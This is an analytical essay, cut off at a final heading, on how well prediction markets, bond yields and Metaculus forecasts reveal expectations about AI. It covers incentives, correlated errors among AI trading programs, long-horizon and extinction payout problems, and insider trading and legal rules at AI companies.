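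Adding traders can make a price worse for a while. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examined Intrade, an earlier real-money exchange, around the release of American opinion polls. Each poll set off a rush of trading by less experienced traders, and prices became less efficient until experienced traders arrived hours later. A dramatic AI launch could have the same effect, just when journalists are most likely to look at the price.

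A sponsor could instead choose the traders. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock, 2024) used data from a four-year forecasting tournament with 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Hanson's formula produced more accurate forecasts than an order book, especially on questions with little trading, and the paper advises managers to find and use small, select crowds. For the college, this might mean inviting 40 people who know the call-centre business to trade with Hanson's formula. This would exclude the engineer whom nobody thought to invite, and the result would be close to an expert panel with betting.

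### When everyone has read the same thing

Forty traders are much less useful if they all rely on one report. Suppose that each trader's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points, and treat the price as a simple average of n estimates, which is only roughly right. If ρ is the correlation between any two traders' errors, the typical error of the average is

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 25 traders whose errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the error falls to 4 points. If ρ is 0.5, the error falls only to 14.4 points, and even 2,500 traders would reduce it only to 14.1, because adding traders doesn't remove the error they share.

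Getting informed people to trade is a different problem from getting a demographically varied group to trade. In the anonymized records of Kalshi's 2024 election trading that Crane and Strumpf obtained, 86% of the traders were male and half were under 30. Yet over the final month, the prices were more accurate than every poll-based forecast of the presidential race, both nationally and in the seven closest states. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home areas voted. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns.

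So a market full of young male programmers isn't necessarily a bad source on AI. But the evidence comes from one election, and from a contest with many polls and a lot of money traded. Most AI contracts look more like Kalshi's contracts on 24 House of Representatives races, which drew less than $250,000 in total. In those races, a poll-based model did better than Kalshi, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.241.

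Traders who rely on the same source can make the same mistake, even when they have good reason to be careful. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold in which users asked about their own plans, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The plans succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, while markets on outside events were off by only 0.9 points. Other traders could see what the person intended but knew little about the person's habits. Much of the correction in prices came late, from the person's own trades.

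Outsiders betting on Model X may be in the same position if their only information is Lab A's target date. The people who could correct them work at Lab A, and the company or the law may forbid its employees to trade.

### Playing for points and reputation

Manifold shows that people will trade on AI even when they can't win real money. A formula there always provides a price, however obscure the question. The markets on outside events studied by Chen and colleagues had a small average error despite a median of only 12 traders besides the creator. But that error is based on the last price before each market closed, when more than 80% of these markets were priced below 20% or above 80%, so many of the answers may already have been fairly obvious.

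Evidence on whether real-money markets forecast better than play-money ones is mixed. Earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that the two were about equally accurate for sport, but that real money improved accuracy for other events. According to research described in Works in Progress, Manifold and Metaculus both forecast the 2022 US midterms more accurately than the real-money sites Polymarket and PredictIt (PredictIt has low betting limits). Reputation can also be a reward, since a high rank on Metaculus may lead to work at a forecasting consultancy or a hedge fund.

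Play money works least well when answering a question takes costly research. An economist who needs $5,000 for her time won't do the work for points, and an error can last if nobody corrects it. In an experiment on Manifold, a play-money site, randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, and the effect was larger in markets with fewer traders. Play money is still an inexpensive way to test a question's wording and see whether anyone cares about it.

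### Insurance against AI

Hedgers could take the place of gamblers in markets that aren't fun. A call-centre worker might spend $2,000 on 10,000 Yes contracts on the college's question, at 20 cents each. She would receive $10,000 if employment in her occupation fell by at least 10%. A company that sells AI customer service software does badly if employers keep their staff, so it could take the other side. Both would reduce their financial risk, and informed traders would have someone to trade with.

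The usual objection is that yes/no contracts are poor insurance. If employment falls by 9.9%, the worker gets nothing, and if it falls by 40%, she gets no more than she would for 10%. She could also lose her own job while national employment holds steady. Buying contracts at several thresholds would solve the first problem. If she bought 2,500 at each of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, her payout would rise from $2,500 to $10,000 as the fall in employment grew. But this would divide an already small group of traders among four markets, and it wouldn't solve the second problem.

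Whitaker and Mazlish raise a more basic objection, that when many firms want to insure against something, banks usually build a better product than a yes/no contract. Firms also care less about an event than about its effect on prices and profits, which they can already hedge. The release of GPT-5 is one of the essay's examples of something traders could hedge but didn't. A firm that fears AI can buy shares in AI companies today, in a far larger market.

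That argument is persuasive for large companies and for contracts on model releases, but less so for workers, because no ordinary investment pays out when the number of call-centre jobs falls. However, workers would have to know about the contract, understand it and tie up savings until 2028, and few seem likely to do that. Hedging demand might come through an insurer or a trade union that bought contracts for thousands of people.

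### AI programs as cheap traders

An AI program will research a dull question for a few dollars, which could greatly reduce the subsidy a market needs. Under Hanson's formula, the sponsor had to risk about $172,000 to pay for the economist's $5,000 of research. If the research costs $8, the sponsor could lose at most about $275 by the same calculation. Sponsors could then afford markets on hundreds of occupations, although the subsidy would have to be larger to pay for a program that updated its forecast every week.

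Programs already trade a lot on Manifold. Excluding purchases by each market's creator, they made 17% to 20% of purchases in the markets that Chen and colleagues sampled. Results for individual programs are less well documented. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that his company's programs outperformed most human traders on a play-money site in 2024, using models that are now obsolete, but he gives no figures. The owner of CalibratedGhosts, a program on Manifold, estimates that it uses about $10 of computing a week and wins play money worth about the same. He thinks most of its success comes from obscure markets, fast reactions to news, and large numbers of small bets. This suggests that a program can cover its computing costs in markets too small to attract professional traders.

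Cheap trading programs don't remove the no-trade problem, because their owners also want to profit. If the engineer at Lab A keeps winning money from the programs, their owners will set wider spreads or withdraw them. A sponsor could pay the owners to stay, but that would be a subsidy for market making. And if the programs only use public documents, the college could buy the same forecast for $8 without a market. The programs are most useful when they keep a market open cheaply until someone with private knowledge arrives.

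The programs may also make the same errors, since many of them run on models from the same few companies and search the same web pages. If 100 programs each have a typical error of 20 points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, their average would still typically be off by about 18 points. The market would look healthy, with a narrow spread and constant trading, but its price would contain little more information than one program's answer. Different brand names are weak evidence that programs' errors are independent, so a sponsor should look at past errors and recruit programs that use different models and different data, such as job advertisements or company accounts.

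A shared error does benefit an outsider who spots it. If 100 programs all offer to sell contracts at 30 cents and the true chance is 60%, she can buy far more than she could in a thin market. Her profit pays for her research, and her purchases move the price toward the truth. This works only if she has enough money to outweigh the programs' trades and didn't get her opinion from the same AI model they use.

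## Questions that pay out years from now, or in a changed world

Someone who knows a lot about AI and has plenty of money may still ignore a contract on AI that pays out in 2031. The contract would tie up her money for five years, and by then AI might have changed the world so much that her winnings were worth little. Both problems are worst for the questions that matter most to policymakers, such as whether AI will take over most human work or cause a catastrophe.

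### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract pays $1 in five years if an event happens, and a trader thinks the chance is 30%. She can earn 4% a year in safe government bonds, so a dollar due in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵, or 82.2 cents, today. To her, a Yes contract is worth 0.30 × 82.2 = 24.7 cents and a No contract is worth 0.70 × 82.2 = 57.5 cents. She buys Yes only if it costs less than 24.7 cents. A No contract costs a dollar minus the Yes price, so she buys No only if Yes costs more than 42.5 cents. At any Yes price between those two, she doesn't trade.

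The gap widens as the payout gets further away.

| Payout in | Value today of $1 | Yes prices at which she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.2¢ | 28.8¢ to 32.7¢ |
| 2 years | 92.5¢ | 27.7¢ to 35.3¢ |
| 5 years | 82.2¢ | 24.7¢ to 42.5¢ |
| 10 years | 67.6¢ | 20.3¢ to 52.7¢ |
| 24 years (about 2050) | 39.0¢ | 11.7¢ to 72.7¢ |

*Save 2050* (2026), a design for a worldwide forecasting system, claims that a prediction about 2050 would give people almost no incentive if they had to wait until then for the result. That is a little strong if traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, but a trader who could earn 10% a year from shares would value a dollar paid in 2050 at only 10 cents today.

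She could also sell early if other traders come to agree with her. Traders in a futures market have a reason to correct errors before a contract expires, because they know the futures price will have to match the actual price of the goods at expiry. As *Save 2050* points out, a contract on 2050 has no such check for decades, and its price may mostly reflect noise and sentiment.

Waiting costs also make unlikely events look more likely. Suppose all informed traders put the chance of some event in five years at 5%. If a dollar paid in five years is worth 82.2 cents today, a No contract is worth 0.95 × 82.2 = 78.1 cents to them, so they won't buy No until the Yes price passes 21.9 cents. If gamblers push the price up to 20 cents, informed traders have no reason to push it back down, and an official sees 20% for an event they all put at 5%. Waiting costs also make very likely events look less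 likely. Werner Antweiler developed a theory of this bias toward 50 cents in 2012, and a later study of the Intrade exchange found a bias of this kind in contracts with more than 100 days to run.

### Interest on open positions

The obvious remedy is for the exchange to pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%, according to Maresca.

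Suppose the exchange pays 4% interest and the Yes price stays at 30 cents for five years. The interest comes to 6.5 cents. With the expected payout of 30 cents, the total is 36.5 cents, which is what 30 cents would have grown to in bonds. A No contract at 70 cents also breaks even. The trader therefore has a reason to buy Yes at any price below 30 cents, and No whenever the Yes price is above 30 cents. At Kalshi's 3.25%, the trader still has no reason to buy either contract when the Yes price is between about 29 and 33 cents.

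Interest is a weaker incentive to trade for someone who would otherwise own shares. If she expects 10% a year from them, she still won't trade when the Yes price is between about 22 and 49 cents. The exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so if she buys 1,000 contracts for $500 and the price halves, she earns interest on $250.

Too few long contracts have settled since the exchanges introduced interest to show whether interest makes prices more accurate, so Maresca tested this in simulated markets with AI traders. Each session had ten traders, all running on GPT-5.2 and starting with $10,000 each. They traded on an event with a true chance of either 5% or 95%. They didn't know the chance, but each privately saw the results of 200 random draws with that chance of success. After ten rounds of trading, they put their remaining cash into a safe investment or a riskier one. The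 event was either four days or two years away, and positions either earned interest or didn't. Maresca ran each of these four combinations 100 times.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final bid-ask spread | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |
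| Total traded per session | $135,239 | $120,057 | $157,395 |

The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of error, compared with about 6 points in a version of Antweiler's model. Paying interest removed about 83% of that 0.72-point increase but did not clearly narrow the final spread. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the long-horizon problem, partly because distant events are harder to predict anyway.

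I think the simulation probably understates the problem. All ten traders got good information for free and traded only to maximize their wealth, not for fun. Little pushed the price away from the truth, so the weak incentive to correct mistakes didn't matter much. Maresca also left out cautious traders after pilot runs because they kept most of their money out of the market. The effect on participation is more convincing because it follows directly from the returns on offer, and participation matters because a market with more money in it is harder to manipulate.

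Interest only compensates people for waiting, so a long contract may still need a subsidy to make research worthwhile.

### When the winnings may be worthless

Suppose another trader puts the chance of an event at 40% and thinks that, if it happens, there is a 50% chance that money will no longer matter to her. AI might have killed everyone or made everything so abundant that nobody needs money, or a new regime might have seized people's savings. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* lists extinction and expropriation among the problems it leaves unsolved.

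Leaving interest aside, she faces three possible futures:

- The event doesn't happen, and a Yes contract pays nothing (60%).
- The event happens, money still matters, and Yes pays a useful dollar (20%).
- The event happens and money doesn't matter (20%).

She can ignore the 20% chance that money becomes worthless, because money she had kept in the bank would be worthless too. Yes pays out in 20 of the remaining 80 percentage points, so she will pay at most 20/80 = 25 cents for it. If everyone agreed with her, the price would be 25 cents even though everyone put the probability of Yes at 40%. Paying interest wouldn't correct the price, because the interest would also be worthless in that future.

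In general, if q is her belief and d is the chance that money stops mattering if the event happens, the most she will pay is

q × (1 − d) / (1 − q × d)

| Belief | d = 0 | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¢ | 5¢ | 1¢ | 0¢ |
| 40% | 40¢ | 25¢ | 6¢ | 0¢ |
| 80% | 80¢ | 67¢ | 29¢ | 0¢ |

Readers can't infer traders' beliefs from the price alone. A price of 25 cents could mean that traders think the event has a 25% chance and expect money to keep its value, or that they think it has a 77% chance and that money would probably be useless afterwards. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) derives a similar result for financial assets. Comparing the prices of two assets that pay on the same date reveals only what investors believe about futures in which payouts still have value.

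A Yes contract on human extinction is worth nothing to traders, however likely they think extinction is, because nobody would be left to collect. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* gives this as a reason to expect markets to work less well for dates of human-level AI, which many people think might lead to extinction. The price of a Yes contract can still be above zero. If the contract runs for five years and pays no interest, a No contract is worth only 82.2 cents today, even to someone certain to collect on it. The Yes price could therefore be anything up to about 18 cents without attracting a seller, whether traders put the chance of extinction at 1% or 60%.

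Less extreme changes also distort prices. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will make her three times richer, and that an extra dollar would then be worth a third as much to her. She would pay up to about 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if this happens. Now suppose a call-centre worker thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will lead to layoffs that include her, and that a dollar would then be worth twice as much to her. She would pay up to about 57 cents for a $1 contract on the layoffs. Prices are therefore likely to understate the chance of extinction or abundance, but they could overstate the chance of mass unemployment if many buyers want insurance.

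### Betting on a future without payouts

One way to bet on extinction is for the optimist to pay the pessimist now and be repaid later if the world survives. In an essay on AI and interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the extreme example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year. If she borrows $10 for a year at zero interest, she expects to repay $5 on average, so she would want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%.

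Two people could make a similar bet privately. An optimist gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist promises to repay $150 in five years if the world still exists. At 4% interest, $100 today is equivalent to $121.67 in five years, so a pessimist who accepts for financial reasons must put the chance of extinction above 1 − 121.67/150, or about 19%. The optimist's acceptance is much weaker evidence of his beliefs. If he would otherwise have bought bonds, which would also be worthless after extinction, he should take the deal whatever he believes.

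This would be hard to turn into a public market. The pessimist gains only if she spends the money while she can, but exchanges require traders to deposit the most they could lose, so she would have to lock up $150 to receive $100. Without a deposit, the lender has to trust her to repay money she has already spent. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow to fund AI safety work, which makes sense for a few wealthy people but wouldn't produce a public price.

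Exchanges could instead list shorter questions that settle while money still matters, such as the one-, two- and five-year contracts on employment that *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes. Readers would then have to judge for themselves how the short question bears on the long one. Suppose a two-year contract on whether AI will do most of the research at a leading AI company costs 30 cents. An official thinks the chance of a later catastrophe is 20% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is

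0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 7.4%

A colleague who estimates 60% instead of 20% gets 19.4%. The two got only the 30% from the market, and they still disagree about the danger.

A third approach pays forecasters without waiting for the event at all. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose that people give their forecasts one after another, and that the market has some chance of ending after each forecast. When it ends, everyone except the last few gets a payment based on how close their forecast p was to the final forecast r:

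r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)

This score is highest when a forecaster's probability p equals the final forecast r. If the final forecast is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores −0.61, a forecast of 50% scores −0.69, and a forecast of 10% scores −0.76. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so has more information than anyone before her, which makes her forecast a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Forecasters could get their money within days, even on questions about extinction.

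The weakness is that people may try to predict one another instead of the world. If everyone expects the final forecast to be 10% because a famous survey gave that figure, they can all say 10% and do well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, doubts that an ordinary market could work this way and compares such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, in which the organizers paid out on final prices because the replications took too long. The forecasts were 75% correct, but the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so this is not evidence that they would have done as well without that expectation.

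Of these fixes, shorter-term questions seem most useful for a public market, because readers can check the answers. Scoring forecasters against one another may be worth trying for questions about extinction, where the alternative is an unpaid survey.

### Reading AI expectations from interest rates

Bond prices already contain some information about what investors expect decades from now, and far more money is at stake in bonds than in event contracts. The argument for reading AI expectations from them uses a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

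r = ρ + σ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and g is expected economic growth. The term ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, which depends partly on how likely they think they are to die first, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

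With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define transformative AI as AI that causes either growth above 30% a year or human extinction. Their earlier essay modelled how various forecasts of its arrival should affect the real rate on 30-year loans:

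| Assumption about transformative AI | Effect on 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points higher |
| 45% chance by 2043 | About 3 points higher |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points higher |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 points higher |

The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in the data used by Chow and colleagues had never passed 5%. They concluded that investors put very little weight on transformative AI arriving within ten years. If investors were wrong, a trader who bet against them could make money as soon as they changed their minds, without waiting for the AI to arrive. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-point rise in long-term rates would move at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market.

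Using interest rates as a forecast avoids much of the payout problem, because people who fear extinction would save less today, which would push rates up now. But a sudden AI takeover could come before investors changed their minds, so a trader betting on higher rates might never collect. Interest rates also don't separate good outcomes from bad ones. In the model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from zero to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Share prices are even harder to interpret. AI could raise company profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worthless.

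Past data give the theory some support. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. However, the data cover only a few decades and include no growth anywhere near 30%.

Several economists have since challenged the claim that AI must raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents an objection from Nicholas Decker. If AI makes goods much better without making them more expensive, a future dollar will buy more enjoyment, so people may save more and rates may fall. Fear of extinction may not raise rates much either, because a family that spends its savings will be poor if the world survives.

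AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who gets rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In that paper's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that rates would rise substantially before the AI arrived, because households would compete to build up the wealth that would later determine their share of AI labor. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on assumptions that can't be checked using bond prices.

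The best evidence so far on how investors react also fits poorly with the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields (the interest rates implied by bond prices) fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

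Read literally, the simple theory implies that each release made investors expect about 0.05 points less growth a year, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to lower growth forecasts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up, calls the direction a puzzle. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that yields could fall without investors lowering their growth forecasts. One possible reason is that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Another is that AI's gains would go to rich people who save most of their income, which would increase demand for bonds.

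The bond market seems to respond to AI news, but nobody has established what the response means. The low interest rates of 2022 are therefore weaker evidence against early transformative AI than they first appeared, and officials shouldn't try to infer from today's rates when it will arrive.

### How Metaculus's dates have moved

Metaculus publishes forecast dates, which journalists often quote. It has two long-running questions, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and one, with stricter criteria, on the first general AI system. The table gives the median forecasts, the dates by which forecasters see a 50% chance of such a system. Its figures come from saved copies of the Metaculus site, including two from Longterm Wiki, and from a 2023 report by The Decoder.

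| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved earlier by about 25 years between 2020 and 2023 and has since moved later. It was two and a half years away in July 2023, and two years away in both December 2024 and June 2026. The forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier by 21 months in the two months to February 2025, then later by three years over the following year.

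Andrews and Farboodi found that after some model releases, the Metaculus date for general AI moved later, while other Metaculus forecasts, such as the chance of human-level AI before 2040, on average became more optimistic about progress. A later date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters have become less impressed by AI, since the date depends on how one question defines general AI. Forecasters can also be very uncertain, which the median alone doesn't show. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, but forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026 and a 25% chance that it would come after April 2038.

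These dates are forecasts rather than market prices, because nobody trades on Metaculus. This helps in some ways with distant questions, since forecasters have no money tied up and lose nothing financially by predicting a future in which money is worthless. But someone who knows that the date is wrong by ten years can't make a lot of money by correcting it, as a bond trader could. They can only add their forecast to about 1,800 others, on a question that may stay open until December 2199.

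## Insiders at AI companies and what the law allows

Employees at a few AI companies are best placed to spot a badly wrong forecast about AI, because they see training results, failed tests and release plans long before anyone else does. If they traded on this information, the public could learn something from the price. Much of the hope that markets could make AI companies more transparent depends on such trades. But employees learn these things in confidence, and their employers generally forbid them to use the information for their own gain. Traders whose knowledge comes from such a position of trust are called insiders. The trades that would be most informative to the public often involve breaking a promise and are sometimes illegal.

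### One trade, seen from both sides

Suppose an engineer at Lab A learns that Model X has failed its safety tests, so the chance of a release by 1 March is 10%. In the invented order book for the contract on that release, traders are bidding 42 cents for 300 Yes contracts and 40 cents for another 600. She takes the other side of all 900 by buying No at 58 and 60 cents. She pays $534 and can expect a payout of 0.90 × $900 = $810, so her expected profit is $276. The Yes price falls below 40 cents, which gives a hospital that was planning around the release a reason to reconsider its plans.

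The $276 comes from whoever posted the bids. If a market maker with a 3-cent spread posted them, it has to buy and resell 9,200 contracts to make up the loss. A small market's total volume may be lower than that. Cautious market makers will lower their bids, raise their asks, or stop quoting when they think an announcement is near.

Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which a market maker can't tell informed customers from uninformed ones, shows both effects. Suppose the release will happen, the price starts at 50 cents, and 10% of customers know the outcome. Each purchase then multiplies the odds of release by 55/45, and each sale divides them by the same factor. The price reaches 90 cents once purchases outnumber sales by 11, which takes about 110 customers on average.

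| Share of customers who know | First bid and ask | Extra purchases needed to reach 90¢ | Average number of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45¢, 55¢ | 11 | 110 |
| 20% | 40¢, 60¢ | 6 | 30 |
| 50% | 25¢, 75¢ | 2 | 4 |

With more insiders, the price gets close to the truth much sooner, but everyone else pays more to trade. At an ask of 75 cents, an ordinary customer pays 25 cents more than the contract is worth on public evidence. In the model she trades anyway, but in practice many customers like her would leave. A few insiders in a busy market probably make the price more accurate at a tolerable cost to everyone else. In a market with 35 traders, just suspecting that one of them works at Lab A could lead market makers to stop quoting prices.

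Insiders also have a reason to hide their trades. The engineer wants the price to stay wrong until she has finished buying, so she may split her order into small pieces or spread it over several accounts. In a standard model that Albert Kyle published in 1985, an insider who trades once keeps her order small enough that it removes only half of the market's uncertainty, measured as variance.

A market price may reveal little of what an insider knows, as a criminal case about a military secret suggests. This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* reports that prosecutors charged an Army Special Forces sergeant in April 2026. They allege that he knew about a planned US operation in Venezuela, staked about $33,000 on Polymarket and made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 7 December. Those sums imply that he paid about 8 cents per contract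 on average. If the allegation is true, the market price implied a roughly 8% chance of the operation while at least one trader knew it was coming.

Insiders also have reason to trade late, which limits the public benefit. An engineer who hears in October about a product launch planned for March would have to tie up her money for five months if she bet right away, and the plan may change. Waiting until the week of the announcement is safer. The public then gets a few days' warning of a product launch, which is much less useful to a government than early news of a failed safety test.

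### What is known about OpenAI, Google and Manifold

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. The company said its policies forbid staff from using such information for personal gain. The dismissal is established, but the misconduct is OpenAI's own finding. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell how much money the employee made or whether the trades moved a price.

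Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions on Polymarket around OpenAI events. It looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, for example, 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 in total on the correct answer.

That pattern looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that 13 people had inside information. They may all have read the same rumor, or one person may have opened all 13 accounts. Luck can also look suspicious if the search starts from winning bets. Suppose 400 people who know nothing each open an account and make one large bet at 25 cents. About 100 will win, and each winner will be a new account with one big, correct bet. To judge the 77 positions, we would need to know how many similar accounts lost.

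The federal case against a Google engineer involves much more money but, as far as the public record shows, concerns bets on search rankings rather than on AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" and then bet on Polymarket under the alias AlphaRaccoon. Prosecutors say he risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The complaint, unsealed on 27 May 2026, charges him with wire fraud, money laundering and violating the Commodity Exchange Act. These allegations have not been proven in court. A conviction would matter for AI markets because the same method would work just as well with an AI company's release calendar.

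The traders behind other suspicious bets have not been identified. In February, six Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million on the timing of US strikes on Iran, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps, cited by UA.News in *US Senate approves bill banning bets on wars and death*. Kalshi knows its customers' names, which makes it easier to penalize them, and it has fined and suspended two traders for using confidential information.

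Manifold allows insiders to trade, so its markets might show what they add. One market moved as the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023. Hundreds of people had signed the statement before it came out, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so many people had the chance to trade early. But the price may have moved because people read the statement quickly once it was published. A run of correct trades from signatories' accounts hours before publication would be stronger evidence of insider trading. Manifold's traders were also using play money, so the episode can't show how market makers with real money would react.

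### When a price gives away a dangerous secret

People can learn from a price that something is possible, even though they can't learn from it how to build a weapon. For example, traders might bet on whether an AI system will find a way to take over a widely used phone by June. If an insider's trades push the price from 5% to 60%, criminals learn that such a flaw probably exists and is worth looking for, perhaps before the manufacturer has fixed it. In the Venezuela case, a sharper price movement could have warned the soldiers' targets.

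A contract on security incidents is much more dangerous when it names the company, the product and the month, because it gives attackers a specific target. A contract on whether any AI company will report a serious security incident this year gives them almost no help, but a government would also find it less useful.

Leaks to competitors create a different risk. If a lab sees a jump in the price of a contract on a rival's early model release, it may cut short its own safety tests to avoid coming second. This can happen even if the trader who moved the price was wrong.

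Companies would also respond to leaks by sharing information with fewer employees. If managers at Lab A expect staff to bet on test results, they may restrict the results to ten people instead of two hundred. Market prices would then reflect less inside information, and fewer engineers could notice that a result was alarming. This harm is hard to measure, but it could easily outweigh the value of slightly better forecasts of release dates.

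An engineer who is worried about Model X can report the concern instead of betting on it. Unlike a market price, a report can include evidence and explain the danger. Since January 2026, California law has also protected some AI company staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But an official may not act on a report or make it public, whereas everyone can see a market price. Markets are a poor substitute for whistleblowing, though they may provide a useful warning when nobody is willing to speak up.

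### Betting on an outcome you control

Outsiders sometimes try to manipulate a market's price, but a company's staff can change the event itself. Suppose the engineer buys 10,000 No contracts on Model X at 55 cents each. She gains $4,500 if the release slips past 1 March, and one well-timed bug report might delay it. For a well-paid engineer, $4,500 is probably not worth the risk of dismissal. But if a subsidy made 200,000 contracts available at that price, she could gain $90,000, so a subsidy large enough to make research worthwhile can also make sabotage worthwhile.

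Bets on Yes are more worrying because an unsafe release could hurt people, while a delay is usually an inconvenience. A manager who had bet heavily on Yes would have a reason to overlook a failed test and release the model anyway. Contracts on AI accidents are worse still, because somebody responsible for preventing an accident could profit from letting it happen.

Regulators have dealt with a similar problem before. In June 2010, the derivatives regulator approved contracts on how much a film called *Takers* would earn in its opening weekend. A studio knew things that other traders didn't and could influence the result, much as Lab A can with Model X. The CFTC (2026) describes the safeguards:

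- Anyone with a large position who also controlled a film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens had to tell the exchange about such decisions.
- Studios and distributors that traded on their own films had to keep their traders apart from people with confidential information.
- Their employees who compiled the box-office figures could not trade at all.

An independent company collected the box-office figures that settled the film contracts, and it had a reason to keep them accurate. The rules for these contracts would translate fairly well to AI. A person who sets release dates could disclose large positions, and people who run a benchmark could stay out of contracts on its scores. The rules would work less well at a small AI company where inside information spreads informally to everyone. The film contracts were also never properly tested, because Congress banned futures on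 box-office receipts within weeks.

The simplest protection is to choose events that no insider can influence, such as the national employment figures in the college's contract. An AI company's staff might still know before others how good the next customer service model will be.

### Who may trade on what they know?

American derivatives law is more tolerant of private knowledge than many people expect. A grain company may buy wheat futures because it knows its own orders are about to rise, since the market exists partly so that such firms can insure themselves. What the law forbids is fraud, which includes taking confidential information from someone who trusted you and trading on it. For Model X, the likely results are these:

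| Trader | Source of knowledge | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | Job advertisements and published papers | Lawful |
| Lab A engineer | Internal test results | Fraud if she breaches a duty to Lab A |
| Her friend | A tip from her | Both may be liable |
| Federal official | Government tests of Model X before release | A 2010 ban on using government secrets may apply |
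| Lab A itself | Its own plans | May trade on its own information in general, but manipulation law and exchange rules could stop it |

In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff warned traders about misusing confidential information. Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026) connects the warning to two insider cases that an exchange had handled itself. Exchanges can set stricter rules than the law does. Kalshi, for example, bars employees of the source that settles a contract from trading that contract.

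The engineer's problem is the breach of duty, which Lab A could in principle remove by giving permission. It might let staff bet up to $500 each on a published list of questions, such as whether its next model will reach a certain score, and exclude anyone who can affect the result. The exchange would have to agree, and other traders would need to know that staff were betting. Staff could not earn much, but the price could reflect some of what they believed. Lab A could also run a market inside the company and publish its price, so that no outsiders' money would be involved. The weakness of both schemes is that Lab A chooses the questions and could leave out embarrassing ones.

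A university-run market might be another legal option. CFTC staff have long tolerated two small, nonprofit research markets, the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, by promising in letters not to recommend enforcement. The Iowa letter limits how much each person can risk and how many people can use the market at once. The PredictIt letter covers political events and economic indicators but excludes war, terrorism and assassination. A similar market on employment would be close to what these letters already allow, while one on benchmark scores would probably need a new letter. Small stakes would give traders less reason to try to influence events, but also less reward for doing research.

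### Recording where traders work

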